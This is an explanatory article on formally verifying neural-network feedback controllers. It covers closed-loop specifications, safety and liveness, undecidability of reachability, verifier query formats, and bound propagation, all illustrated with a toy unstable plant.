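# Verifying learned feedback controllers: the guarantees we want and the properties tools can check

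## What would we like to prove about a learned controller?

A learned feedback controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At regular intervals it takes in measurements of the system's state, and its output sets the next command, such as how far to turn a rudder or how hard to brake. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates the first work on neural networks in control to the 1960s. Deep learning has revived the idea, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among its current uses. A wrong command in these settings can do serious harm even if the controller performs well on average, so researchers try to prove in advance that the system will behave. A proof needs an exact statement of what "behave" means, called a specification,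 and a good one is harder to write than it looks.

### Plant, controller and loop

The system being controlled is called the plant. In a proof, the plant is a set of equations that determine how its state changes given the current state and input. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The glider's state is six numbers: two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical position. Its only input is the position of its centre of mass, which the controller shifts to pitch the nose up or down. The controller is a tiny neural network with six inputs and one output, which the researchers trained on records from nine simulated flights to imitate a conventional controller.

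The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the network's output changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. An open-loop check leaves out the plant and treats the network as a function from inputs to outputs. Tran and Xiang (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that specifications for a network alone are usually conditions on its outputs, while those for the closed loop are conditions on the plant's states. Whether a collision occurs depends on those states, so the closed-loop conditions are the ones that ultimately matter.

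Under sampled control, a digital controller runs its network only at fixed intervals, and the plant keeps the last command until the next reading. *ReachNN* (2019) formalizes this for a control step of δ seconds. Between time iδ and time (i+1)δ, the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u(iδ)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The state x changes throughout the step, while the input u stays at the value the network computed at the start. The glider's network runs every 0.5 seconds, so the reading behind each command is half a second old by the time the next command replaces it.

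The hold is easy to overlook, but it changes the system being analysed. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition for closed-loop verification tools. One of the four tools in the 2026 round, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so its developers analyse every benchmark as if the network updated its output at every instant, which is strictly speaking a different system.

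### A plant with one state variable

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show nearly every difficulty in the subject, and the same one will serve throughout:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Here k counts control steps, x is the state and u is the controller's command. The term w is a disturbance, a push from outside such as a gust of wind, which the controller does not choose and cannot foresee. With no command and no disturbance the state grows by a fifth at every step, so the plant is unstable and needs steady correction. The controller is a network with two hidden neurons:

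π(e) = 0.7 − 0.7·ReLU(e + 1) + 0.7·ReLU(e − 1)

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. When e is below −1, both ReLU terms are zero and the output is 0.7. Between −1 and 1, only the term with e + 1 is active, and the output is 0.7 − 0.7(e + 1) = −0.7e. Above 1, both terms are active, the e's cancel, and the output is −0.7. So π(e) is −0.7 times e, with e clipped to the interval [−1, 1]. Here e is the error, the state minus its desired value. Until a target is introduced, the desired state is zero, so e = x, and w = 0 as well.

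Close to zero, the state halves at every step, because 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. Farther out, the command has reached its limit, and a positive state becomes 1.2x − 0.7. This is smaller than x only when 0.2x is less than 0.7, which means x is below 3.5. A state that starts at 3 falls to 2.9, 2.78 and 2.64, drops below 1 at the ninth step, and then halves at every step toward zero. A state that starts at exactly 3.5 stays there. A state that starts at 3.6 goes to 3.62, then 3.644, and keeps growing. Negative states behave the same way with the signs reversed.

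(The rule also fits the picture of a held command. A continuous plant with ẋ ≈ 0.182x + 0.912u, read once a second, gives x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). Between readings its state moves in one direction only, so if two successive readings lie inside a safe interval, everything in between does too. Plants with more state variables offer no such comfort.)

### Testing and verifying

Suppose an engineer wants this controller to work from every start between −3.6 and 3.6, and tests fifty random starts. The controller fails from starts at 3.5 or beyond on either side. These make up under 3% of the range, so there is about a one in four chance that all fifty tests miss them. Even a test that starts there may not reveal the failure if it is short. A run from 3.51, for example, has only reached about 3.88 after twenty steps.

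Running the loop from chosen starts is testing, whereas verification aims to settle the claim for every start at once. Falsification is the usual name for deliberately searching for one failing run, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that failing to find one guarantees nothing. In the toy example, a line of algebra gives the boundary at 3.5. Nobody has an equivalent for a six-variable glider, so a computer has to do the verification.

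One common method is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can be in at a given time from any allowed start. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. Everett points out that an over-approximation includes every reachable state, whereas sampled trajectories can miss some. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, then neither does the true set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive because those states may not be reachable.

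A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Only soundness is essential, so the tool that Li and colleagues describe can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

Testing is still useful. The developers of CORA, another competition tool, start by simulating random runs, because a failing run makes a proof attempt unnecessary. They then confirm the failing run with set-based analysis, since simulation has numerical errors. Failures do turn up in fully trained networks. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. Attempts to verify the original network produced counterexamples in many regions of the state space, and the researchers changed the training reward and retrained the network.

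### The ideal specification

What would one ask for, if tools were no obstacle? Write X₀ for the set of allowed starts, R for a class of target trajectories, W for a bound on the disturbance, S for the set of safe states and ε for the largest acceptable error. Then:

∀ x(0) ∈ X₀, ∀ r ∈ R, ∀ w with |w(k)| ≤ W at every k:

[ ∀ k ≥ 0: x(k) ∈ S ] and [ ∃ K, ∀ k ≥ K: |x(k) − r(k)| ≤ ε ]

This means that for any initial state in X₀, any target trajectory in R, and any sequence of disturbances within the bound, the state is safe at every step and, from some step K onward, stays within ε of the target. When there is a target, the network's input e becomes the tracking error, x(k) − r(k).

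Kessler and colleagues state an ideal of this type for the glider. From any starting state, at all times t after some t*, they want |x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y*, where x₅ and x₆ are the horizontal and vertical positions and the target is the descending line x₆ = −x₅. The formula has one target, no disturbance, and no separate safe set. No fixed region of air is dangerous for such a drone, so safety means staying near the line. The formula also measures distance to a path, not to a moving point. A glider that stays near the line but runs ten seconds late satisfies it, whereas |x(k) − r(k)| compares the state with the target at the same moment.

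The first quantifier ranges over starting states. A property that has to hold over the whole operating region is global in state, but that region must be bounded. Kessler and colleagues let the starting state range over all real numbers, and under that definition the toy controller fails because it fails from 3.6. The extent of the starting set X₀ is therefore part of the claim, and in practice X₀ is often very small. In one benchmark from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, a swinging weight has to steady a cart on a spring. All four state variables must stay between −2 and 2, starting from a box 0.1 wide in each. The starting box fills about four ten-millionths of the safe box's volume.

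The word "global" causes some confusion here because Kessler and colleagues also use it for conditions on the network's output over every input within the range of the training data. Such a condition covers all states in that range but does not involve time.

We would also like the guarantee to be global in time, which is a separate demand. The time span a guarantee covers is its horizon, and ideally the horizon has no end. If the safe set is [−5, 5] and the toy loop starts at 3.51, the state is safe for 27 steps and unsafe on the 28th. A proof of safety for 20 steps would be correct but would not reveal the later failure. How much this matters depends on the application. The cruise-control benchmark in the same competition asks whether a car keeps its safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front begins to brake. By the benchmark's own equations, the car in front still has more than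 two thirds of its speed after those 5 seconds, so the benchmark does not cover braking to a full stop. Kessler and colleagues want an unlimited horizon because a glider may stay aloft for as long as the air carries it.

A controller that brings the state to zero from everywhere in X₀ has been shown to work for only one target, zero. If the toy controller has to hold the state at 0.5 instead, the error becomes e = x − 0.5. The loop comes to rest where x = 1.2x − 0.7(x − 0.5), which gives x = 0.7, so the state stays 0.2 above the target permanently. This happens because the plant keeps pushing the state away from zero. Countering that push takes a constant nonzero command, which this network gives only when the error is nonzero. A guarantee that is global in targets rules out such failures for every r in R, where R must exclude the targets that no allowed command could follow.

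The specification must hold for the worst allowed disturbance, not just an average one. In the toy loop, a state that starts at 3.2 returns to zero when w = 0. Under a constant push of w = 0.1, it drifts outward to 3.24 and then 3.288, because the push lowers the point of no return from 3.5 to 3. The specification includes ε because, under the same push, a state that starts near zero settles at 0.2, so a controller that is working well would fail a requirement of zero error. Everett's formulation also allows sensor noise, which makes the network act on a slightly wrong state. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, does not fit the scheme directly. Everett suggests choosing a confidence interval for such noise, but the guarantee then no longer covers every disturbance.

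### Safety and convergence

Requiring x(k) to be in S at every step is a safety property, and requiring the error to end up small is a liveness property. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in the 1970s. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the ideal specification already has this form.

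If the state leaves [−5, 5] at step 28, no later step can undo the violation. But if the tracking error is still large after a million steps, it might become small at the next step and stay small. Simulation alone can therefore neither refute nor confirm the tracking requirement, however long it runs.

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) distinguishes guarantee properties, where something good happens at least once, from persistence properties, where something good holds continuously from some point on. Tracking is a persistence property. The distinction matters in practice because many closed-loop specifications require less than persistence. For example, the "reach" property in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires that for every initial state there is a step, no later than the horizon T, at which the state is in a goal set whatever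 the disturbance. The property still holds if the state leaves the goal set one step later.

A safety guarantee can be nearly meaningless without a convergence guarantee. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a program that must never let two processes use a resource at once, and that meets this requirement by never letting any process use it. Similarly, a controller could meet a safety requirement by holding the state at zero regardless of the target.

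Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. To prove safety, as Manna and Pnueli explain, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving liveness requires a quantity that measures the distance still to go and an argument that it keeps shrinking. (Control theorists package both arguments as certificates, functions of the state whose one-step conditions cover all time.) In the spacecraft study, the successful proof for the retrained network did not establish that the deputy ever reaches the chief. According to the study, that would require also proving that the deputy, once it is moving towards its goal, always gets closer by at least some fixed amount within a set number of steps.

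Fixing the settling time turns the tracking demand into a safety property. We choose a number K in advance and require |x(k) − r(k)| ≤ ε at every k ≥ K. A violation then occurs at a specific step, the first at or after K where the error exceeds ε, and nothing later can repair it. The whole specification is now that the state must never leave a time-varying region, which is S before step K and the part of S within ε of r(k) from K onwards. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed more generally that a response that comes "eventually" is classic liveness, while a response within a fixed time has much in common with safety.

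The drawback is that one K has to work for every start, target and disturbance, whereas in the original formula K may depend on all three. In the toy loop, every run that starts strictly between −3.5 and 3.5 converges to zero. But a run from 3.49 needs 31 steps to get below 1, and the number of steps grows without limit as the start approaches 3.5, so no single K works for the whole interval. For the smaller set X₀ = [−3, 3], K = 13 is enough for ε = 0.1. A larger state always leads to a larger next state, so the run from 3 stays above every run from a lower start, and it falls below 0.1 at step 13. By symmetry, the run from −3 stays below every run from a higher start and rises above −0.1 at the same step. Even with K fixed, the rule still covers infinitely many steps.

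### From output bounds to long-run tracking

No existing tool can check the ideal specification. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that even whether a loop can ever reach a bad state is undecidable in general. So people prove weaker statements. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, sorts the available methods by how long their guarantees last. Open-loop tools cannot establish that the loop stays safe over time, closed-loop tools can do so for a finite horizon, and proofs of invariance, which show that the loop never leaves some set of states, hold for all time.

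Every line of the table is true of the toy loop with w = 0. The control envelope in the fifth line is a rule that gives, for each state, the commands already known to be safe there.

| Property | What it amounts to in the toy loop | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | The command is always between −0.7 and 0.7 | None (network only) |
| Local robustness | Moving e by up to 0.1 from 0.5 changes the command by at most 0.07 | None (network only) |
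| Safety over a bounded horizon | From any start in [−2, 2], the state stays in [−3, 3] for 20 steps | Steps 0 to 20 |
| Reaching a goal by a deadline | From any start in [−2, 2], the state is within 0.1 of zero at step 20 | Step 20 |
| Obeying a control envelope | At each x in [−3, 3], the command lies between −3 − 1.2x and 3 − 1.2x | None in the check itself, all time through the envelope |
| Safety for all time | From any start in [−3, 3], the state never leaves [−3, 3] | All steps |
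| Convergence to a fixed point | From any start strictly between −3.5 and 3.5, the state tends to zero | The long run |
| Long-run tracking | From any start in [−2, 2], for any constant target in [−0.5, 0.5], the error ends up within 0.25 and stays there | The long run |

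## Why can't a tool check that specification directly?

There are three obstacles to checking the specification directly. First, no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether the specification holds. Second, restricted versions of the problem, such as those with a fixed horizon, are often decidable but take a lot of computation. Third, the input format that most network verifiers share cannot express the full specification. A faster computer would help only with the second obstacle.

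### A computer program disguised as a controller

Schilling and Zimmermann proved that the reachability problem is undecidable. The problem is to determine, given a plant, a ReLU network, a set of starting states and a set of target states, whether any starting state leads to a target state after some number of steps. If the target states are the unsafe ones, a "no" answer means that the loop is safe for all time. They showed that a procedure that always answered correctly would also solve a version of the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

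They use the version for two-counter machines. Such a machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter (a counter at zero stays at zero), jump to a given line if a counter is zero, or stop. With a suitable encoding, a two-counter machine can run any computer program, and no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it ever stops.

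Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann make these three numbers the state of the plant, and they build a network that maps them to the three numbers one instruction later. Each line ℓ gets a switch, a small piece of network whose output a is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 when p is any other whole number. One formula that does this is

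a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

The switch feeds a gadget that carries out the instruction on line ℓ when a = 1 and copies its inputs unchanged when a = 0. Writing c for the counter that the instruction uses, the following formulas work:

- Add 1: c becomes c + a, and p becomes p + a.
- Subtract 1: c becomes ReLU(c − a), and p becomes p + a.
- Jump to line m if c is zero: p becomes p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c).

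In the jump formula, ReLU(a − c) equals 1 only if line ℓ is the current line and the counter is zero. In that case the new p is m, and otherwise the machine moves to the next line.

The gadgets run in parallel, and the network adds their outputs. If the machine has k lines, the last of which is the stop instruction, there are k − 1 gadgets. At the stop line, every gadget copies its input. At any other line, one gadget carries out the instruction and the other k − 2 copy their inputs. The network therefore subtracts k − 2 copies of the input from the sum, which gives the next state, or the same state if the machine has stopped.

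Suppose line 0 of a machine adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 stops the machine. If we write the state as (line, first counter, second counter), the machine goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (1, 2, 0), and never reaches line 2. This is easy to see for a three-line program. But another machine could search for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers and stop if it found one. Deciding whether that machine stops would mean settling the conjecture.

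The plant makes the network's output the new state, so P(x, u) = u. The only allowed initial state is (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains the states in which p is the number of the stop line. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the machine stops, which completes the proof.

The question is already undecidable for modest networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, although the layers get wider as the program gets longer. One hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs and outputs may grow with the program. In that variant, the former layers sit side by side, seven passes through the loop replace one, and a 1 cycles through seven extra state variables to mark every seventh pass. Neither version includes disturbances, a moving target, uncertainty about the start, or any physics, all of which the ideal specification must also cover.

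### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every system, so every sound verifier must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. We can still prove some systems safe. In the toy loop with no disturbance, for example, a larger state always leads to a larger next state, 3 goes to 2.9, and −3 goes to −2.9. Every run that starts in [−3, 3] therefore stays there forever, which is a complete proof of safety.

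Schilling and Zimmermann also found a class of plants for which the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure always finds a violation if one exists but may never stop otherwise. The class contains the plants that a finite automaton can describe when it reads numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. These include plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, such as models of adaptive cruise control. The procedure computes which states the loop can reach after one step, then two, and so on, and checks each time whether any are in the target set.

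The toy plant belongs to this class too. Suppose states beyond 5 in either direction are unsafe. With starting states between −3.6 and 3.6, the procedure finds a violation at step 15. With starting states between −3 and 3, it runs forever, even though the two-line argument above proves the plant safe. Stepping forward can refute safety, but confirming it for an unlimited horizon takes a proof of invariance.

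Confining the state to a bounded range does not restore decidability. The counters in the proof can grow without limit, while a real plant stays within some physical range, but a bounded system can also perform any computation. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, had already built a universal computer from about 1,000 neurons whose outputs feed back as inputs. Their activation function clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. The network stores its memory in the digits of these values, because a fraction between 0 and 1 can have as many digits as the computation needs.

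A related result needs only two state variables. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) considers continuous maps from the unit square to itself that follow a different linear rule (plus a constant) on each of finitely many pieces. For these maps, reachability is undecidable, and so is whether every starting point eventually reaches a given region. ReLU networks can compute any such map, so both results also hold for loops with a copy-only plant. For maps with one state variable, like the toy loop, the paper listed the general reachability question as open in 2016.

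Convergence is no easier to check than safety. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) recounts a proof by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for linear systems with clipped values. Global asymptotic stability means that every run converges to the rest point and that runs starting near it stay near it. Milan Korda observed that a small ReLU network can do the clipping, so the problem is still undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, which is the same type of loop as the toy example but with more state variables. Accepting a small numerical tolerance does not help over unlimited time either, according to *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014).

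Schilling and Zimmermann note that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants even with no controller, so the network is not always the cause. Undecidability can arise even when the equations look fairly simple. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, showed that no algorithm can tell, for every differential equation built from polynomials, whether runs that start close to a rest point stay close. Korda credits the result to ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then formalized it in the proof-checking language Lean. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) shows that convergence from every start is also undecidable, even for polynomials whose terms all have the same degree. So replacing the network with a hand-written formula would not make the ideal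 specification decidable for nonlinear plants in general.

Finite precision restores decidability in principle. If every state variable is a 32-bit number, the loop has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one, so a tool could check the specification by simulating from every starting state until a state repeats. The toy loop has about 4.3 billion states, which a computer can manage, but the glider's six variables give 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is too many to simulate. Bazille and colleagues proved that reachability with rounding after every step is PSPACE-complete from two dimensions up, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems discussed below. Also, only the controller runs on a computer. The glider's physical state is not rounded to 32 bits, so a proof about rounded states does not necessarily apply to the real plant.

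### The price of a finite horizon

With a fixed number of steps and a linear plant, the question becomes decidable, but answering it can take too long. Even a single pass through the network can be slow to check. In their 2017 paper on the early verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfying given linear constraints makes a ReLU network produce an output satisfying given linear constraints. A "yes" answer therefore always has a short proof that is quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding the answer takes exponential time in the worst case.

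The claim was right, but its proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. To show that a "yes" has a short proof, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input with a reasonable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU neuron is active (passing its value through) or inactive (returning zero). Once this activation pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

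The hardness half of the proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into a network whose inputs stand for true (1) and false (0). Because inputs can be any real number, the network needs a part that detects values other than 0 and 1. The original proof used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, which misses nearly all of them. With ε = 0.1, for example, an input of 0.5 gives zero and is accepted as a truth value. Sälzer and Lange replaced this detector with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, because an algorithm can then try every pattern of active and inactive neurons.

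Worst cases are not typical cases, though. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. (That share should not be read as a success rate for networks in general, because people who propose benchmarks choose problems to fit a time limit.)

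Checking a closed loop multiplies the work because the network runs again at every step. To check T steps at once, a tool can unroll the loop by connecting T copies of the network, each to the next, through the plant's equation. If the network has n ReLU neurons, the unrolled network has nT, and the number of conceivable activation patterns rises from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿᵀ. The toy network has two neurons but only three possible patterns, because the neuron with e − 1 is never active without the other. Over 20 steps, those three patterns can be combined into 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

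Only 19 of these sequences occur from starts in [−3, 3]. A run may begin with up to nine steps at the upper command limit or up to nine at the lower one, and it stays in the middle piece from then on. A verifier still has to prove that the other sequences are impossible. Good tools use a strategy called branch and bound to rule out huge numbers of them at once, but how well this works depends on the loop.

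ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, illustrates the scale of the problem. In its neural version, 45 networks with 300 neurons each choose the turn advisories. Ladner and colleagues mention that early checks of single passes took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies the closed loop over 20 seconds, with one network running each second. Unrolling the loop would give 6,000 neurons, and the advisory at each step also determines which network runs next. Clavière and colleagues instead compute over-approximations of the reachable states.

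Repetition alone makes the problem hard. Bazille and colleagues showed that reachability within T steps is NP-complete for their maps of the unit square, if the size of the problem counts every step. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly B. The digits of one state variable record which numbers to include, and each step reads off a digit and updates the running total in the other variable. So even with only two state variables, the possible starting states can encode an exponential number of cases.

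A single pass through a network with one ReLU neuron is easy to check, since there are only two activation patterns. But asymptotic stability concerns behavior over unlimited time, and deciding it is NP-hard in general even for a closed loop whose network has just one neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*.

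All of this assumes that the plant is linear or piecewise linear. If its equations contain products of variables or sines, fixing the activation pattern no longer leaves a linear program. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual fallback, which is over-approximation over a bounded horizon. The error of this method can build up from step to step.

### What the standard query format can express

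Even with unlimited computing time, an engineer would have to put the question in a form that the tool accepts. For most network verifiers, that is VNN-LIB, the text format that the VNN-COMP competition uses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the original format as a subset of linear arithmetic without quantifiers, in which a query can refer to only one network.

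Version 2.0 allows more. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a finite list of networks, each with inputs and outputs of fixed size, followed by assertions built from "and", "or", comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. The tool must determine whether any input values make all the assertions true. To prove a property, we therefore describe a counterexample and have the tool show that none exists.

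A fair amount of the toy problem can be written as a query. For one step, the tool searches for an x₀ between −3 and 3 whose command u₀ = π(x₀) makes 1.2x₀ + u₀ larger than 3. A similar assertion covers next states below −3. To check safety over more steps, the query declares one copy of the network per step (20 copies for 20 steps) and links the copies with assertions such as x₁ = 1.2x₀ + u₀. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, this equation becomes two inequalities, −0.1 ≤ x₁ − 1.2x₀ − u₀ ≤ 0.1.

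The rest of the ideal specification fits less well:

| Part of the specification | What VNN-LIB 2.0 offers |
|---|---|
| Every start in a box or polyhedron | Linear constraints on the first input |
| Every step k ≥ 0 | Nothing direct: each step needs its own copy of the network, and the list of copies is finite |
| A step K after which the error stays small | Nothing direct, for the same reason |
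| Every target trajectory in R | A finite stretch only, with r(0), …, r(T) as extra unknown inputs |
| Products of state variables in the plant's equations | Multiplication in the assertions |
| Sines, cosines or exponentials in those equations | Nothing direct |
| Motion between two readings | Nothing direct: the format has no derivatives |

The row on targets may suggest a stronger guarantee than a query can give. If the target can move by at most 0.05 per step, a query can state that limit for each of the first T steps, and the result covers every such target up to step T. It does not cover problems that a target causes only after step T.

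Even when a nonlinear constraint can be written down, a tool may not be able to solve it. The 2026 competition included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems that exists only in the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 files when they encountered constructs they did not support. Extending linear verifiers to polynomial constraints is a separate research topic.

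For years, people have worked around the format by moving parts of the problem into the network. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark compares the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear function of its input. Its designers added a connection that carries the input through to the network's output, so that a constraint on the outputs could involve both the input and the controller's output. Another benchmark, on power grids, needs sines and cosines, which its designers built into the network as extra layers. The cersyve benchmark goes further and combines the plant, controller and safety certificate in a single network for each control task.

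These tricks are legitimate, but they have drawbacks. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network is not the one that will run on the machine, and that merging prevents a tool from reusing results about one copy of a network when it analyzes another. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on quadrotor stability, replaces the plant's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about that loop carries over to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

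To check the requirement without the plant, we would have to derive from the closed-loop requirement an equivalent condition on the network. Aircraft engineers do something similar with ordinary software when they refine the requirements for a whole system into a specification for each component. Clavière and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for neural networks, because nobody can usually write a correct and complete specification of what the network should do. For ACAS Xu, the system requirement is that no other aircraft may come within 500 feet. That doesn't determine which advisory is right in each situation, since an early weak turn and a later strong one may both avoid a collision. Engineers can instead write partial conditions, each linking a set of inputs to acceptable outputs.

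## What can be checked about the network on its own?

Most network verifiers check whether every input in a given set produces an acceptable output, which requires no model of the plant. In control, the two most common properties of this kind are output bounds and local robustness.

### Output bounds and local robustness

An output bound fixes a set D of inputs and two limits, a and b, and requires that

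∀ e ∈ D: a ≤ π(e) ≤ b

For a network with several inputs, D is usually a box, with a range for each input. If D is the whole operating range, the bound can show that the network's commands always stay within an actuator's limits, such as the mechanical stops on a rudder. Clipping the commands in software also keeps them within those limits, and needs no proof. With a smaller D, we can use the same formula to rule out certain commands in specific situations. In the toy loop, a positive command pushes a positive state the wrong way, so we might require π(e) ≤ 0 for every e in [0, 2].

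Local robustness concerns the surroundings of a single input e₀. For a radius δ and a tolerance η, it requires that

∀ e with |e − e₀| ≤ δ: |π(e) − π(e₀)| ≤ η

The usual application is sensor noise. In the toy network, any reading within 0.1 of 0.5 gives a command within 0.07 of the correct one. If that held at every state, a loop with a noisy sensor would behave like a loop with a perfect sensor and an extra disturbance of at most 0.07, and a proof about the loop could use that bound. A check at one point does not show that the bound holds at every state, so *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also defines global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other give outputs within η. The toy network passes with η = 0.7δ because its slope is never steeper than 0.7. The check is much harder for larger networks because it needs two copies of the network and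 covers the whole input range. In 2017 it worked only on small networks.

Some controllers choose from a short list of commands. Such a controller is locally robust at e₀ if it chooses the same command for every input within δ of e₀. It cannot be robust at every point unless it always chooses the same command, because inputs on opposite sides of a switching boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

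### How a verifier works

Suppose a tool has to prove that π(e) ≤ 0 on [0, 2]. The formula shows that the true range there is [−0.7, 0], but the tool has to derive this from the weights.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. If e is in [0, 2], then e + 1 is in [1, 3], and ReLU leaves that unchanged. The other neuron's input, e − 1, is in [−1, 1], so its output is in [0, 1]. The network's output is then between 0.7 − 0.7·3 + 0 = −1.4 and 0.7 − 0.7·1 + 0.7·1 = 0.7. The interval [−1.4, 0.7] contains the true range, so the method is sound, but the interval is too wide to prove the property. The upper limit of 0.7 is too high because it combines the first neuron's smallest value, which occurs only at e = 0, with the second neuron's largest value, which occurs only at e = 2.

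Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping each quantity as an expression in e. The first neuron is active throughout [0, 2], so its output is exactly e + 1. The second is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign, so the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU curve: (0, 0) and (2, 1), which gives e/2. Substituting it gives

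π(e) ≤ 0.7 − 0.7(e + 1) + 0.7·(e/2) = −0.35e

This is never positive on [0, 2], which proves the property.

The lower limit depends on which line the tool uses to bound the ReLU from below. ReLU(e − 1) is at least 0, which gives π(e) ≥ −0.7e and a lower limit of −1.4. It is also at least e − 1, which gives π(e) ≥ −0.7, the exact answer. Any line s·(e − 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

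A tool that picked the slope 0 could still recover the exact range by splitting the problem at e = 1. On [0, 1], the second neuron is inactive and π(e) = −0.7e, with range [−0.7, 0]. On [1, 2], both neurons are active, the terms in e cancel, and π(e) = −0.7. The tool has to keep the linear expressions to see this cancellation, since plain intervals would still give [−1.4, 0] on [1, 2].

Sometimes no choice of slopes gives tight bounds. Over [−2, 2], both neurons are unstable, and the best relaxation of this kind gives [−0.875, 0.875], while the true range is [−0.7, 0.7]. Splitting the interval at zero recovers the true range, because each half then has only one unstable neuron.

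Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute bounds on the current piece. If they prove the property there, discard the piece.
2. Otherwise, look for an actual input in the piece that violates the property. If there is one, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, split the piece in two and repeat.

A tool can split the range of an input, or it can split a neuron into an active case and an inactive case. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Once every neuron in a piece has a fixed state, the network is linear there, so with exact arithmetic the procedure always ends. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, as one would expect of an NP-complete problem, but it is usually far smaller. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix the states of all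 the others.

### Why a well-behaved network can still fail

The toy network's command never exceeds 0.7 in size and never changes by more than 0.7 per unit of input. Both facts hold for every input, so they are stronger than any local check. Yet from x = 4 the state goes to 4.1, 4.22 and 4.364, and it keeps growing. The output bound is part of the cause, because at x = 4 the plant adds 0.8 per step and the controller can subtract at most 0.7.

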